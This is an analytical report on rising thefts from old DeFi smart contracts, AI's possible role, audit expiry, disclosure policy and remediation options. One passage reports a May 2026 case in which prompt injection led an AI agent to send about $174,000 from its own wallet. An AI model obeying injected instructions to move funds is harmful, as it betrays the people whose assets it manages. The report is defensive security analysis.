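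The proportion of real findings varies widely. In the *SmartMemory* study, 80% of the warnings described a real mismatch, and about half described an exploitable flaw. zkSecurity had one model search the Bron Labs library and another check its work, and 30 findings still needed human review. The firm described four in detail. Developers fixed the rest before zkSecurity could validate them, which suggests that others had found many of the same problems.

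Public bug bounties also receive a mixture of genuine and invalid reports, on a much larger scale. Ng (2026) writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that the platform HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Several platforms date the surge to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out. AI has helped researchers find more genuine flaws, but it has also increased the number of invalid and duplicate reports, so the rise in reports is poor evidence of how many new flaws people are finding.

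AI scans of audited code sometimes find no real flaws. The nonprofit MAGIC Grants ran V12, an AI auditor from Zellic, on an Ethereum contract that Trail of Bits had already reviewed. According to AI Productivity's *AI Auditor Scores 0 Real Findings on Ethereum Smart Contract Security Test*, V12 reported four vulnerabilities but later withdrew two, and the other two were also wrong. If Trail of Bits had left no flaws behind, zero real findings was the correct result, and the test doesn't show much about how well V12 would do on weaker code. But "fixing" one of the false alarms would have introduced a vulnerability into the contract.

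## Are attackers already using AI on old contracts?

AI agents can find serious bugs that auditors missed, so attackers could be using these agents to steal from old contracts. The July warning implies that attackers are exploiting old contracts more often, that AI is the reason, and that the contracts had passed an audit. The evidence for the increase is strong, but the evidence that AI caused it is circumstantial, and few of the thefts clearly involved a flaw in audited code.

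### How much the attacks have increased

Natalie Newson, a senior blockchain investigator at CertiK, told Cointelegraph that attackers exploited code flaws in 73 contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 146, about 3.2 times the 2025 total.

Attacks on newer contracts increased too, but much less. CertiK recorded 240 code-flaw incidents in 2025, covering contracts of every age, and 204 in the first half of 2026. Halving the 2025 figures makes the two periods comparable:

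| Code-flaw incidents | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts at least a year old | 22.5 | 73 | +224% |
| Newer contracts | 97.5 | 131 | +34% |
| All contracts | 120 | 204 | +70% |
| Share at least a year old | 19% | 36% | |

In older data studied by Landsman and colleagues, about 20% of hacks came more than six months after launch. The 2025 share is roughly the same, but a share of 36% is well above that.

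Chance is unlikely to explain the increase. The two periods together contain 118 attacks on old contracts over 18 months. At a constant rate, a third of them, or about 39, would have fallen in the six months of 2026, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual number was 73, more than six standard deviations higher. This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, which they aren't, because thieves copy one another. Even if the attacks came in groups of four, the gap would still exceed three standard deviations.

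The increase seems to have begun before 2026. CertiK counted 7 in October 2025, nearly twice that year's monthly average of 3.75. In December, attackers hit old contracts from Ribbon Finance, Rari Capital and Yearn, all well known during the DeFi boom of 2020–2022, according to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026). The monthly average rose to about 12 in the first half of 2026.

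Hacken reports that 18 of the projects exploited in the second quarter of 2026 were at least three years old, but this doesn't independently confirm that attacks on old contracts are increasing. The figure measures the age of the project, not the contract, so it could include a project founded in 2020 that lost money through a contract launched last month. It also includes thefts through stolen keys. Hacken gives no earlier figure for comparison, so the case for an increase depends mainly on CertiK.

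### Explanations that do not need AI

The number of old contracts grows all the time, because every contract joins the group on its first birthday. The expected number of attacks on them is

*N* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of old contracts worth robbing and *h* is the rate at which attackers rob them. If *h* had stayed the same, *N* would have had to grow 3.2 times. The midpoints of the two periods are only nine months apart, so the contracts that turned one year old in those nine months would have had to outnumber all the earlier ones by more than two to one.

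The raw number of deployments can grow that fast, but Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million new contracts and only 2,849 passed their filters for source code, trading and funds. The number of old contracts worth robbing is unlikely to have tripled in nine months, though some growth certainly contributed.

The price of ether, Ethereum's currency, fell by around 40% between January and June 2026, so higher prices are unlikely to explain why attackers were robbing more old contracts. Protos values the 8,535 ether stolen from the Truebit protocol in January at $26 million, or about $3,050 each. Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* values the 1,158 ether stolen from an old Aztec contract in June at about $2.04 million, or about $1,760 each.

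CertiK may also have become better at noticing small thefts. That would inflate the figures for contracts of every age, but perhaps more for abandoned ones, which have no team to report a loss.

Copying is a more promising explanation. After the Truebit theft, automated bots repeated the attack. Futureswap, an apparently abandoned trading platform, lost money twice in about a month, first through its voting system and then through a contract without published source code. Other thieves can also learn where to look from each successful theft. A security researcher known as storming0x had already described an attacker "specifically targeting legacy contracts." A few groups that specialize in old code could account for dozens of incidents, whatever tools they use.

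Thieves were exploiting retired code before AI agents were very good at it. Blockport's *Forgotten DeFi contracts cost $22.5M; Raydium loses $1.34M* lists a loss of roughly $5 million in March 2025 at the trading service 1inch, through an obsolete component. A few months earlier, agents could reproduce only 2% of the recent attacks in Anthropic's tests.

Older tools could also find apparent flaws in bulk without AI. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits in which six analysis tools flagged 23,327 contracts as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them, and most of the money at risk was in a small number of contracts. Somebody still had to work out which flaws were real and which contracts held money. AI agents can do much of that sorting, so they could matter even where older tools had already flagged the flaw.

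If attacks on old contracts had grown by 34%, like those on newer ones, there would have been about 30 in the first half of 2026. The other 43 or so need an explanation that applies specially to old contracts. AI has to share those 43 with copying, specialization, better counting and the growing number of old contracts. (It could also have contributed to the 34%.)

### Why attribution is so hard

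The blockchain records who sent a transaction, which contract it called and where the money went, but not how an attacker found the flaw. A person who spent three weeks reading the code and an AI agent that needed an hour could send identical transactions.

The evidence that would show whether a thief used AI is on the thief's computer or in an AI company's logs. Investigators rarely get the computer, and a thief who runs a downloadable model on private hardware leaves no company logs. Newson said that "proving whether AI was used to find an exploit can be difficult." Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that defenders will stay behind without better audit trails and standard logging of what agents do. Such logs would help when a legitimate company's agent goes wrong, but thieves have no reason to keep them.

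Some people have tried to get around this by comparing theft dates with model release dates. Hacken considered the claim that new flagship models explained the number of incidents in the second quarter of 2026 and called it speculation.

A theft on 17 June 2026 shows why such comparisons are unreliable. The attacker robbed an old Aztec contract by exploiting a missing constraint in a cryptographic circuit, the same class of flaw that Taylor Hornby had found in Zcash. The theft happened 20 days after the release of the model Hornby used and 13 days after Zcash disclosed its flaw. The dates are consistent with the thief having used that model, having read about Zcash and looked for similar mistakes by hand, or having noticed that somebody had robbed another old Aztec contract three days earlier.

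The 2026 incident records include cases involving AI, but these are not evidence of thieves using it to search old contracts. In May, an attacker used prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) to make an AI agent send about $174,000 in tokens from its own wallet. The attacker returned the money within minutes. Hacken calls this the first documented case of an agent moving funds on a blockchain under malicious instruction. Hacken's first-quarter report also described one of the first known exploits of AI-written contract code, according to NFT News Today's *Why Web3 Lost $482M In Q1 2026* (2026).

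### The signs that investigators use instead

Investigators have no direct proof, so they look at how attackers behave. Ajayi reports "repeated, identical exploit attempts across multiple contracts simultaneously" and says attackers now probe thousands of contracts in minutes. He considers this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance."

A "scripted" attack need not involve AI. A short program can send the same attempt to a thousand contracts, and identical attempts are arguably more likely to come from a script, since an AI agent would tend to adapt to each target. Speed is just as ambiguous. A thief could run many agents at once, but a conventional scanner for known patterns would cover as many contracts for almost nothing.

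The strength of such a sign depends on how much more often it accompanies AI-assisted attacks than other attacks:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × *P*(sign | AI) / *P*(sign | no AI)

Suppose an investigator starts by assuming a 50% chance that an attack involved AI. If bulk probing accompanies 90% of AI-assisted attacks and 60% of the rest, finding it raises that chance to 60%. These percentages are invented. An investigator needs real ones to get much further, and nobody has them. Counting speed and repetition as two separate signs would also be a mistake, because both come from automation.

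Newson pays more attention to which contracts attackers target. She has seen a large increase in exploits of older contracts and of contracts without verified source, which are tedious for people to analyze. This is a better sign of AI use, because people had predicted that cheap AI search would send thieves to neglected code. But other explanations also fit the increase. Investigators also risk circular reasoning if they label a theft as probably AI-assisted because the contract was old, then count it as evidence that attackers are using AI on old contracts.

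The Truebit theft of January 2026 is the most discussed example. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn told DL News that it was a likely candidate for AI involvement, though unconfirmed. The contract was almost five years old, and the flaw was in its pricing logic. Protos identified the flaw as an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage space and wraps around to a wrong value. The developers had used a version of Solidity that did not yet check for this automatically.

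That makes Truebit a natural target for AI, but also for anyone searching contracts from that period with older tools. Integer overflow is one of the best-known types of security flaw.

The thief's other activity doesn't settle the question either. According to Rekt's *Truebit*, the same wallet had robbed the Sparkle protocol twelve days earlier, and one analyst traced the wallet's funding back to November. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* interprets the earlier theft as a sign of systematic scanning, but it could equally be the work of a patient human specialist.

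Truebit also fits poorly with the argument that old contracts were safe because searching them was expensive. The contract once held almost 44,000 ether, worth about $140 million. In the earlier example with a specialist paid $300 an hour, a search paid for itself once a contract held $3 million, so a rational thief should have searched Truebit years ago, when there was far more to steal.

Some thieves may have looked at the contract and missed the flaw, or they may have been put off because its source code was unpublished and they could read only the compiled program. Sully Hanif of Chainalysis warns that attackers now use language models to make sense of such programs at scale. If AI helped at Truebit, it most plausibly did so mainly by making the code readable, but there is no direct evidence that it helped.

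A better test would run models from several dates on old contracts that thieves robbed in 2023 and in 2026. If AI is driving the increase, the 2026 group should contain more flaws that a 2026 model finds and a 2024 model misses, but if attackers are only copying one another or using older tools, the two groups should have similar numbers of these flaws. Cheng and colleagues have done part of this test. Claude Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 of the 2026 attacks they tried, so AI could have carried them out, but they had no earlier group for comparison.

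Some attackers almost certainly use AI on old contracts, since the tools are cheap, widely available and already common among other programmers. But a thief who finds a flaw with AI might have found it anyway with a fuzzer, so AI could play a part in many thefts and still explain only a little of the increase. Several experts told DL News they were convinced AI-assisted attacks were happening at scale. By July, Ajayi was more cautious, telling Cointelegraph that "the hype is ahead of the incident data," though he expected AI's capabilities to catch up quickly.

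### Had auditors passed these contracts?

Even if AI were behind every theft from an old contract, the thefts would show that audits lose their value only if auditors had reviewed the code that failed. A theft from a contract that nobody had audited is a reason to audit contracts at least once.

| Theft | Loss | Evidence of an audit | Was the flaw in audited code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truebit, January 2026 | $26.2 million | No clear evidence | Unknown |
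| TrustedVolumes, Aperture Finance and Ekubo | $10.5 million | No clear evidence | Unknown |
| Aztec Connect, 14–15 June 2026 | $2.28 million | Yes | Disputable, because of a later upgrade |
| Older Aztec contract, 17–18 June 2026 | $2.2 million | No clear evidence | Unknown |
| Thetanuts, second quarter of 2026 | $2.1 million | Yes | Probably |
| Raydium, second quarter of 2026 | $1.34 million | No clear evidence | Unknown |

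**Truebit** is by far the largest. In its summary of Hacken's first-quarter report, NFT News Today names Truebit as a case of legacy code but doesn't say that anyone had audited the contract. Readers could easily take it for an audit failure because it appears under a heading about audits not saving projects.

The next three thefts belong to a group that Chainalysis identified, in which attackers stole $36.7 million from protocols that had never published verified source code. Crowdfund Insider puts the losses at $5.9 million for TrustedVolumes, $3.2 million for Aperture Finance and $1.4 million for Ekubo. The remaining $26.2 million, or 71% of the total, is Truebit's loss, so anyone who cites both the Truebit theft and the Chainalysis total as evidence is counting the same theft twice.

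The published causes of the three smaller thefts are a missing access control, a failure to validate inputs, and a failure to verify a caller's identity, all of which auditors routinely look for. But these contracts had no verified source code, so even if a project had an audit report, its users could not easily have confirmed that it covered the contract the thief attacked. The group is defined by missing source code rather than age, so it provides little evidence about old contracts in particular.

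**Aztec Connect**, a privacy service for Ethereum, has the best-documented history. Its maker, Aztec Labs, deprecated it in March 2023 and gave up the administrative keys in April 2024, after which nobody could change or pause the contract. On 14 June 2026, an attacker took about $2.19 million that users had never withdrawn. The next morning, someone with a different wallet used the same flaw to take about $88,000 more. Rekt's *Aztec Connect* describes the flaw as a mismatch between the transactions the proof system verified and those the contract settled.

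Rekt says that auditors had reviewed the protocol. But the developers upgraded the contract on 10 April 2024, reportedly without an external audit, and Rekt leaves open whether the upgrade introduced the flaw. If the flaw was older, auditors missed it, and an attacker found it years later in code the auditors had approved. If the upgrade introduced it, Aztec Connect is an ordinary case of code changing after an audit, and the old rule of auditing every significant change would have required a new audit.

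Earlier reviewers had looked hard at this code. In 2023, when Aztec Labs could still repair the contract, a researcher found a different critical flaw in it and received a $450,000 bounty.

On 17 June, another attacker took about $2.2 million from a separate, older Aztec contract, part of a 2021 payments product that had not been maintained since 2022. Rekt mentions no audit of it. The flawed circuit had been removed from the project's code repository years earlier, so a reviewer of the current repository would not have found it, but the deployed contract still accepted proofs made with it. A re-audit of an old contract therefore has to examine the deployed contract and anything it still accepts, not just the latest source code.

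The following morning, someone took the last $1,300 or so from that contract by a different route. When the developers retired the product in 2024, they left a standard test account on the list of authorized operators. That mistake was not in the 2021 code, so no audit from that time could have caught it.

The Thetanuts theft is the clearest case of an audit becoming outdated, though nothing links the theft to AI. Nobody had reviewed the older vault since its original audit. The first auditors presumably reviewed the faulty redemption calculation and missed the error, which a second review might well have caught.

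The exchange **Raydium** had disabled deposits to its legacy contracts on its website, but the contracts themselves still accepted deposits. Hacken treats this as a failure to retire the contracts properly. An auditor could have warned the team, but only if asked to review the shutdown.

Of these thefts, only the Thetanuts theft clearly supports the claim that audited code becomes dangerous with age. The Aztec Connect theft may also support it. The two projects lost about $4.4 million in total.

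### Audited projects among the victims

Larger counts cover many more thefts but give less detail about each one. Hacken reports that 14 of the projects exploited in the second quarter of 2026 had been audited, about 21% of the quarter's 67 incidents. NFT News Today reports that six of the first quarter's 44 incidents involved audited projects, which lost $37.7 million in total. One of the six had been through 18 audits, and another had been through five by different firms.

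Like Beyer's 48%, the 21% means little without a base rate. Hacken's index covers 1,427 projects with traded tokens, and 377 of them (26%) have an audit on record. Audited projects are therefore slightly rarer among the victims (21%) than in the index. The comparison is rough, because the victims include exchanges and small protocols that would never qualify for the index, but it gives no sign that attackers are finding audited projects especially easy to rob.

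Hacken goes further and says that in all 14 cases the loss fell outside the scope of a smart contract audit. Its list of causes includes signing devices, servers and administrator keys, which a code review would not cover. But it also includes deprecated contracts, which an auditor can examine just as well as live ones. They are out of scope only because their owners stopped paying for reviews. If Thetanuts is one of the 14, Hacken has classified the best example of a stale audit as a loss that audits were never meant to prevent.

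NFT News Today likewise says that many of the first-quarter losses came from infrastructure, key management, later changes or legacy code, rather than from flaws auditors missed in the code they reviewed. Even 18 audits can't help with a stolen key, and each may have covered different software, so the number of audits is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone checked the part that failed.

Beyer's data cover a longer period and show no rise in the number of audited victims:

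| Year | Exploited projects | With at least one public audit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | 23 | 50% |
| 2023 | 53 | 37 | 70% |
| 2024 | 45 | 23 | 51% |
| 2025 | 59 | 17 | 29% |
| 2026, to 27 March | 15 | 5 | 33% |

The share of victims that had been audited has fallen since 2023. One would expect it to rise if attackers were increasingly breaking into audited code. The fall alone would be weak evidence, because if bugs are easier to find, attackers should also hit many small projects that never paid for an audit, which would lower the share even if more audited projects were losing money. But the number of audited victims also fell, from 37 in 2023 to 17 in 2025. The five in early 2026 correspond to an annual rate of about 21, close to the figure for 2024.

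Beyer's list could miss a recent change for two reasons. It ends in March 2026, before CertiK's monthly count of attacks on old contracts reached 18. It also comes from Rekt, which writes up notable thefts, so it will miss many of the small thefts that cheap AI searches of contracts should produce. Beyer also counts any public audit of a project, so a project qualifies even if the audit covered a different contract or the thief stole a key.

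The most useful missing evidence is therefore the audit history of CertiK's 73 old contracts, specifically whether auditors reviewed the deployed version of each one and whether the flaw was in the part they reviewed. If most of the 73 were never audited, the increase is mainly a warning to people who keep money in unaudited code. The case for re-audits becomes much stronger if auditors had reviewed the flawed code in many of them, even without proof that the thieves used AI.

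## What can be done once a flaw is found in an old contract?

A re-audit protects depositors only if somebody can act on what it finds. The maker of ordinary software can publish a fix for users to install, but the options for a smart contract depend on which powers the developers kept when they deployed it and whether anyone still holds the keys needed to use them.

### An upgradeable contract with an active team

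The team reproduces the flaw on a private copy of the blockchain, writes new logic, gets it reviewed, and uses the upgrade key to install it. The fix then protects every user at once.

Depositors in an upgradeable contract have nothing to install when a flaw is fixed, but a fix to ordinary software usually protects only the people who install it. BTCPay Server, a program that merchants run to accept bitcoin, released a fix for a critical flaw on 7 August 2026. Nearly three months later, thieves used the flaw to empty wallets on servers whose operators had not installed the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit BTCPay Server Flaw to Steal Cryptocurrency* reports that analysts traced about $1.63 million to addresses linked to the thefts.

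Upgrades fail in other ways. Uranium Finance and Blockstream had each written a fix but not yet released it when attackers struck. A rushed change can introduce a new flaw. And if an upgrade needs several people's signatures, a team may discover that some signers have left or lost their keys since 2021.

The fix can also reveal the flaw, as Zcash's developers knew. Developers sometimes disguise a security fix as routine work. Antoine Poinsot, who works on Bitcoin Core, the main software that runs the Bitcoin network, wrote that language models make it much easier to "identify covert fixes," according to the newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust. By the time someone spots the fix, the upgraded contract is safe, but other projects may be running copies of the old code that still contain the flaw.

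A timelock, the enforced delay that Drift lacked, also exposes a contract to attack during an upgrade, because it makes the fix public before it takes effect. With a two-day timelock, a thief has two days to work out what flaw the new code repairs and exploit it. The team can avoid this by pausing the contract first, or by letting a small group skip the delay, though thieves would then have a reason to steal that group's keys.

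### A contract that can be paused

A pause function lets the team switch off deposits, borrowing or withdrawals without changing the code. Pausing is quick and doesn't have to reveal much about the flaw, as the shutdown of Zcash's Orchard pool showed.

Pausing a contract works best when a researcher has reported a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because a theft may be over within minutes. The pause may also fail to cover the faulty function, because the developers chose what it would cover before they knew about the flaw.

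A pause that covers withdrawals stops depositors, as well as the thief, from taking money out. That is acceptable for a day while the team prepares an upgrade. But if nobody can change the code, the team must eventually either reopen a contract it knows is faulty or leave the money stuck. A lending protocol has even less time, because borrowers who can't repay or add collateral are exposed to every price change. The most useful design for an old contract lets the team stop new deposits and risky functions while keeping a simple withdrawal function open, provided the flaw isn't in that function.

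Some teams deliberately give up the power to pause a contract so that nobody can steal or abuse that power. Aztec Labs had done so before thieves robbed Aztec Connect.

### An immutable contract with an active team

If a contract wasn't built to be upgraded, the team can't repair its code, and it can't stop the contract either unless it kept a pause function. It can deploy a corrected version, remove the old one from its website and ask users to move their money. Users who gave the old contract standing permission to take tokens from their wallets have to revoke that permission separately.

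Moving people is slow. Aztec Connect still held more than $2 million over three years after its makers deprecated it.

A public warning would reach more people, including thieves. In the earlier formula *p* = *ρ* × *s*, *ρ* is the chance that a contract contains a serious flaw. Announcing that a particular contract has one raises its *ρ* to 1, even if the announcement gives no details. Suppose that one old contract in 1,000 is flawed, and that a search costs $200 and has a 50% chance (*s*) of finding a flaw that is there. A warning would then lower the amount a contract must hold to be worth searching from just over $400,000 to just over $400.

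The team could start by contacting its largest depositors privately. This might save most of the money, but it leaves small depositors exposed for longer, and anyone who hears about the flaw could leak it.

The other option is a white-hat rescue, in which someone uses the flaw to move the money to safety before a thief can take it. A rescue can fail if the rescuer makes a mistake or if someone copies the method partway through, as bots copied the Truebit theft. Depositors also have to trust the rescuer to return the money. The self-described white hats at Liquid kept about $47 million.

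The Hong Coin rescue in May 2026 avoided these problems. Hong Coin's 2016 public token sale failed, and investors' refunds had been stuck in the contract ever since. CryptoSlate's *Failed Ethereum ICO from 2016 just unlocked 1,003 ETH by exploiting itself* explains that a white hat found a way to reopen the refunds using an integer overflow in the contract's code. The method needed the project's original multisig, a wallet that requires several people's approval.

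The white hat, 0xFlorent_, tested the method on a local copy and shared it privately with the Hong Coin team, according to LeoDex's *Security researcher recovers $2M in locked ETH from nine-year-old HongCoin bug*. Between 26 and 30 May, the team sent 41 transactions that restored refunds without a new contract or intermediary. This freed 1,003.62 ether, worth about $2 million, for 48 investors. About 907 ether was still unclaimed on 31 May, when 0xFlorent_ made the flaw public.

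This rescue was easier than most because the money was trapped rather than exposed to theft. The method required the multisig, so a thief who discovered the method presumably couldn't have used it alone, and the team could take five days over the work. The team could also still be reached and had working keys a decade later. CryptoSlate warns that the method may not work for most other dormant contracts because it relies on both.

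### A contract with nobody to call

In research for Anthropic, Xiao and colleagues searched recent contracts and found two flaws. One, in a service for launching tokens, let anyone withdraw trading fees that belonged to other people. The researchers found no way to contact the developer, and four days later an attacker took the roughly $1,000 in fees. The contract was new, so no audit had gone stale, but anyone who finds a flaw in an abandoned contract would have the same problem reaching its developer.

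The researchers had few good options. Taking the fees would have meant exploiting a live contract without the owner's permission. A public warning would have helped thieves find the flaw. The blockchain shows which accounts are owed money, but not who owns them or how to contact the owners.

The developers of the other flawed contract had left contact details in the source code but didn't answer. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group that coordinates emergency responses in crypto, an anonymous white hat recovered all the money and returned it to its owners. In both cases a stranger acted before the researchers could, so the outcome depended on that stranger's honesty.

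*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contrasts old contracts with the Linux kernel, where anyone who finds a flaw can report it to known maintainers through an established process. A contract's owners may be pseudonymous and have no channel for reports. A monitored security address would cost a team very little, but the team has to set one up before it leaves the project.

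If a contract has been fully abandoned, a re-audit may find a flaw that only a white-hat hacker or a thief can use. Any power to withdraw the money or direct a rescue has to be in place before the developers lose interest.

### Secrets that last for less time

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and keep it secret while the maker prepares a fix. This period of secrecy, called an embargo, works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Suppose it takes thieves *τ* days on average to find it, with the same chance each day. The probability that a secret is still safe after *t* days is

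*e*^(−*t*/*τ*).

| Average time for a thief to find the flaw | Still safe after 4 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 99% | 92% | 78% |
| 30 days | 88% | 37% | 5% |
| 7 days | 56% | 1% | Almost 0% |

A 90-day embargo is a reasonable gamble if *τ* is a year, but will almost certainly fail if *τ* is a month. Nobody has measured *τ* for old contracts, and it must vary a lot, since any current model can easily find some flaws, while others have gone unnoticed through years of expert review.

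Several maintainers of software outside crypto have already decided that flaws found with AI won't stay secret for long. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley as "sorely tempted" to give up on embargoes for these flaws. The Linux kernel's current rules mostly drop them. People who report such flaws have to treat them as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same one within a day, according to It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. Developers post the fix openly and keep private only the code that triggers the flaw.

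In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that attackers no longer need to read a disclosure, because they can ask their own model. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks attackers probably also face the defenders' main bottleneck, working out which of a model's findings are real. That would lengthen *τ*. But a thief can test a suspected flaw in a contract on a private copy of the blockchain and see at once whether it pays, so the bottleneck probably slows attacks on contracts less than attacks on most software.

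For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw, down from 90, and 45 days before publishing any other, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says different people are finding the same flaw more often. It still holds serious reports that have passed the old 90-day deadline, so a shorter deadline won't necessarily make maintainers fix flaws faster.

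### BTCPay Server and Bitcoin Core

The first BTCPay thefts, in August 2026, showed that a private report may give a project little time to act before attackers exploit the flaw. That week, a group of developers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team had begun running AI models over the code of Bitcoin projects, and they reported thousands of findings in hundreds of them. One was a flaw in BTCPay Server that exposed the credentials protecting merchants' payment nodes. Хакер's *Злоумышленники опустошают ноды Bitcoin Lightning* (2026) reports that attackers were apparently already using the flaw by the time the project published its warning. BTCPay Server's *Security Advisory* (2026) told affected users to update immediately. Three days later, Pavlenex (2026) confirmed in *BTCPay Server Security Incident* that some had lost funds.

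The thieves may have found the flaw with their own AI tools, which would fit the timing, but they could also have learned of it from a leak or from the fix itself.

Bitcoin Core changed its disclosure policy eleven weeks later. Under the old rules, set out in Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories*, developers disclosed low-severity flaws two weeks after releasing a major version that contained the fix. They disclosed medium- and high-severity flaws two weeks after the last affected version went out of support, about a year after the fix first appeared. Critical flaws, such as those that allow the theft of coins at the protocol level, had no fixed timetable.

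A high-severity flaw in Bitcoin Core shows how long it could take to fix and disclose a problem. A researcher reported the flaw on 2 November 2024, and four days later a developer proposed a fix under a title about debug logging. The fix reached users in April 2025. The public learned of the flaw only after support for the last vulnerable release series ended in April 2026, according to The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure*.

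iProUP's *Bitcoin cambia sus reglas de seguridad a causa de la IA* (2026) describes a new category for flaws that are easy to discover, for example with a simple question to a language model, whether or not AI actually found them. Developers will fix such a flaw in every major version they still maintain, release the fix as soon as possible and publish the details at the same time. Other flaws keep the old timetable. Poinsot proposed the change on 16 October 2026, arguing that secrecy no longer gives much protection against easily found flaws but does delay the fix. The project adopted the change on 22 October.

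The project soon released fixes much faster. On 23 October, developers confirmed a flaw that let attackers crash some nodes remotely, and they released updates four days later, BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Schock* reports. The 2024 fix had taken about five months from report to release.

### How far this applies to contracts

Poinsot's argument applies well to upgradeable contracts. The team should fix an easily found flaw at once, and it needs to keep the flaw secret only until the upgrade takes effect. Publishing the details after that would help projects that copied the code, but it would be better to warn them privately a little earlier.

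The case for publishing early applies much less well to a contract that nobody can patch. Early publication makes sense for Bitcoin Core because the details arrive with a fix that users can install. With an immutable contract, the details help thieves for as long as any money remains. Secrecy is still useful there, but only while somebody is moving the money out, and a team that keeps quiet without a plan to do that is just hoping that *τ* is long.

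How long the team should wait before announcing the flaw therefore depends on how quickly depositors can withdraw their money. If a phone call to one large depositor would get 90% of it out within a day, the team should make that call before any announcement. If thousands of people have to act and any current AI model can find the flaw, thieves will probably find it soon, and an immediate warning to withdraw is less risky than waiting. The team can still withhold the technical details, as the Linux developers withhold the code that triggers a flaw.

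Standard deadlines don't suit abandoned contracts. From January, Anthropic will ask an outside coordinator for help if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, half the current wait. The token launcher lost its fees after four days. The policy also allows more time for fixes that are hard to deploy, but only on a schedule agreed with the vendor, and an abandoned contract has no vendor and can't be fixed.

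### Withholding the source code

If AI agents can read published source code so cheaply, developers might protect a contract by not publishing its source code. Agents would then have only the compiled program to study, and would make more mistakes. Withholding the source lowers *s* in the earlier formula.

Secrecy also lowers *s* for white hats, so flaws that an honest researcher might have reported stay in place. Users can't check what the contract does or whether an audit covered it. Secrecy may have delayed the theft at Truebit, but it may equally have kept away someone who would have reported the flaw. Xiao and colleagues expect agents to get better at working out what a program does without its source code, so secrecy would protect contracts less while its drawbacks remained.

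Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called DeLLMGuard. The developers publish the source but spread the running system over several linked contracts, so an agent starting from the public address must first work out which code handles the money. Auditors hired by the project get a map of the links. When the researchers tested this with three AI agents on 387 contracts with known flaws, the share of cases in which an agent correctly identified the flaw's cause fell from 23.5% to 6.6%. Among contracts that did not already use a front contract, the method hindered the agents more than withholding the source did. It still worked fairly well when the researchers told the agents how it operated.

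This is decent evidence that developers can publish their source code and still get most of the protection that hiding it would give. But the protection depends on a weakness in current agents, which often found the right contracts and still missed the flaw. Better models may not have that weakness, and somebody could write a tool that follows the links automatically. The method also makes independent researchers' work harder, because they don't get the map.

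Neither approach helps old contracts much. Nobody can rearrange an immutable contract after deployment, and other people already have copies of source code that has been on a blockchain explorer since 2021. A team that took the code down now would mostly inconvenience its own depositors and any white hat who might have helped them.

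## How often to re-audit, what it costs and who pays

A team that can still repair a contract, or get the money out of it, has to decide how often to look for flaws. Frequent reviews cost money, but long gaps leave the contract exposed to attackers with tools that did not exist at the last review.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a review removes every flaw that current tools can find. As the tools improve, the yearly chance of a theft then rises from zero by *g* each year. If the team reviews a contract holding *V* dollars every *T* years, and each review costs *K*, its average yearly cost is

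*K*/*T* + *gVT*/2.

The first term is the price of the reviews and the second is the expected loss from theft. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*K*/(*gV*)).

If a review costs $100,000, the contract holds $10 million and *g* is half a percentage point, the best interval is two years. It falls to one year for a contract holding $40 million and rises to ten years for one holding $400,000.

These inputs are invented, and *g* is the weakest of them. Any expiry date for an audit depends on a guess about *g*, even if the guess is unstated.

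### Does an audit have an expiry date?

Nobody appears to have measured how long an audit stays useful. The closest evidence is *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026), which covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. The researchers found earlier public audits for 68 of the victims and read the reports to see whether any covered the part that failed. In 20 cases, at least one audit did or probably did. Those 20 thefts cost $35.2 million. Two of the three researchers work for ack3, which sells security reviews.

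The 20 cases show that thieves do break audited code. One victim was Ekubo. Press reports had left its audit history unclear, but Gattermayer and colleagues identified the exact version that auditors had reviewed less than six months before the theft.

The audits were between 3 and 56 months old when the thieves struck, with a median of 18 months. It would be easy to turn that median into a rule that audits last a year and a half, but the data don't support one:

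| Age of the closest audit | Thefts | Thefts per month of audit age |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 3 | 0.5 |
| 6 to 23 months | 9 | 0.5 |
| 24 to 56 months | 8 | 0.24 |

If equal numbers of audited contracts existed at every audit age, these figures would mean that risk stays flat for two years and then halves. But far fewer contracts with four-year-old audits may still hold money, in which case the risk could be rising. Settling this would require a count, by audit age, of the audited contracts that thieves did not rob. Gattermayer and colleagues have no such count and say their data can't be used to estimate risk.

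*SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%), but it does not give the ages of the audits. It credits audits with cutting the chance of an exploit by a factor of four, but does not adjust for other differences between the two groups. When Landsman and colleagues adjusted for such differences, they found no reliable link between audits and exploits.

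Nexus Mutual's *Why OpSec Is Crypto's Next Risk Frontier* describes contracts as growing safer as they are "battle-tested over time." Nexus Mutual sells cover against DeFi losses, so it loses money if it is wrong. Its view and the July warning can both be partly true, because attackers may have already exploited the easy flaws while better tools can still expose the rest.

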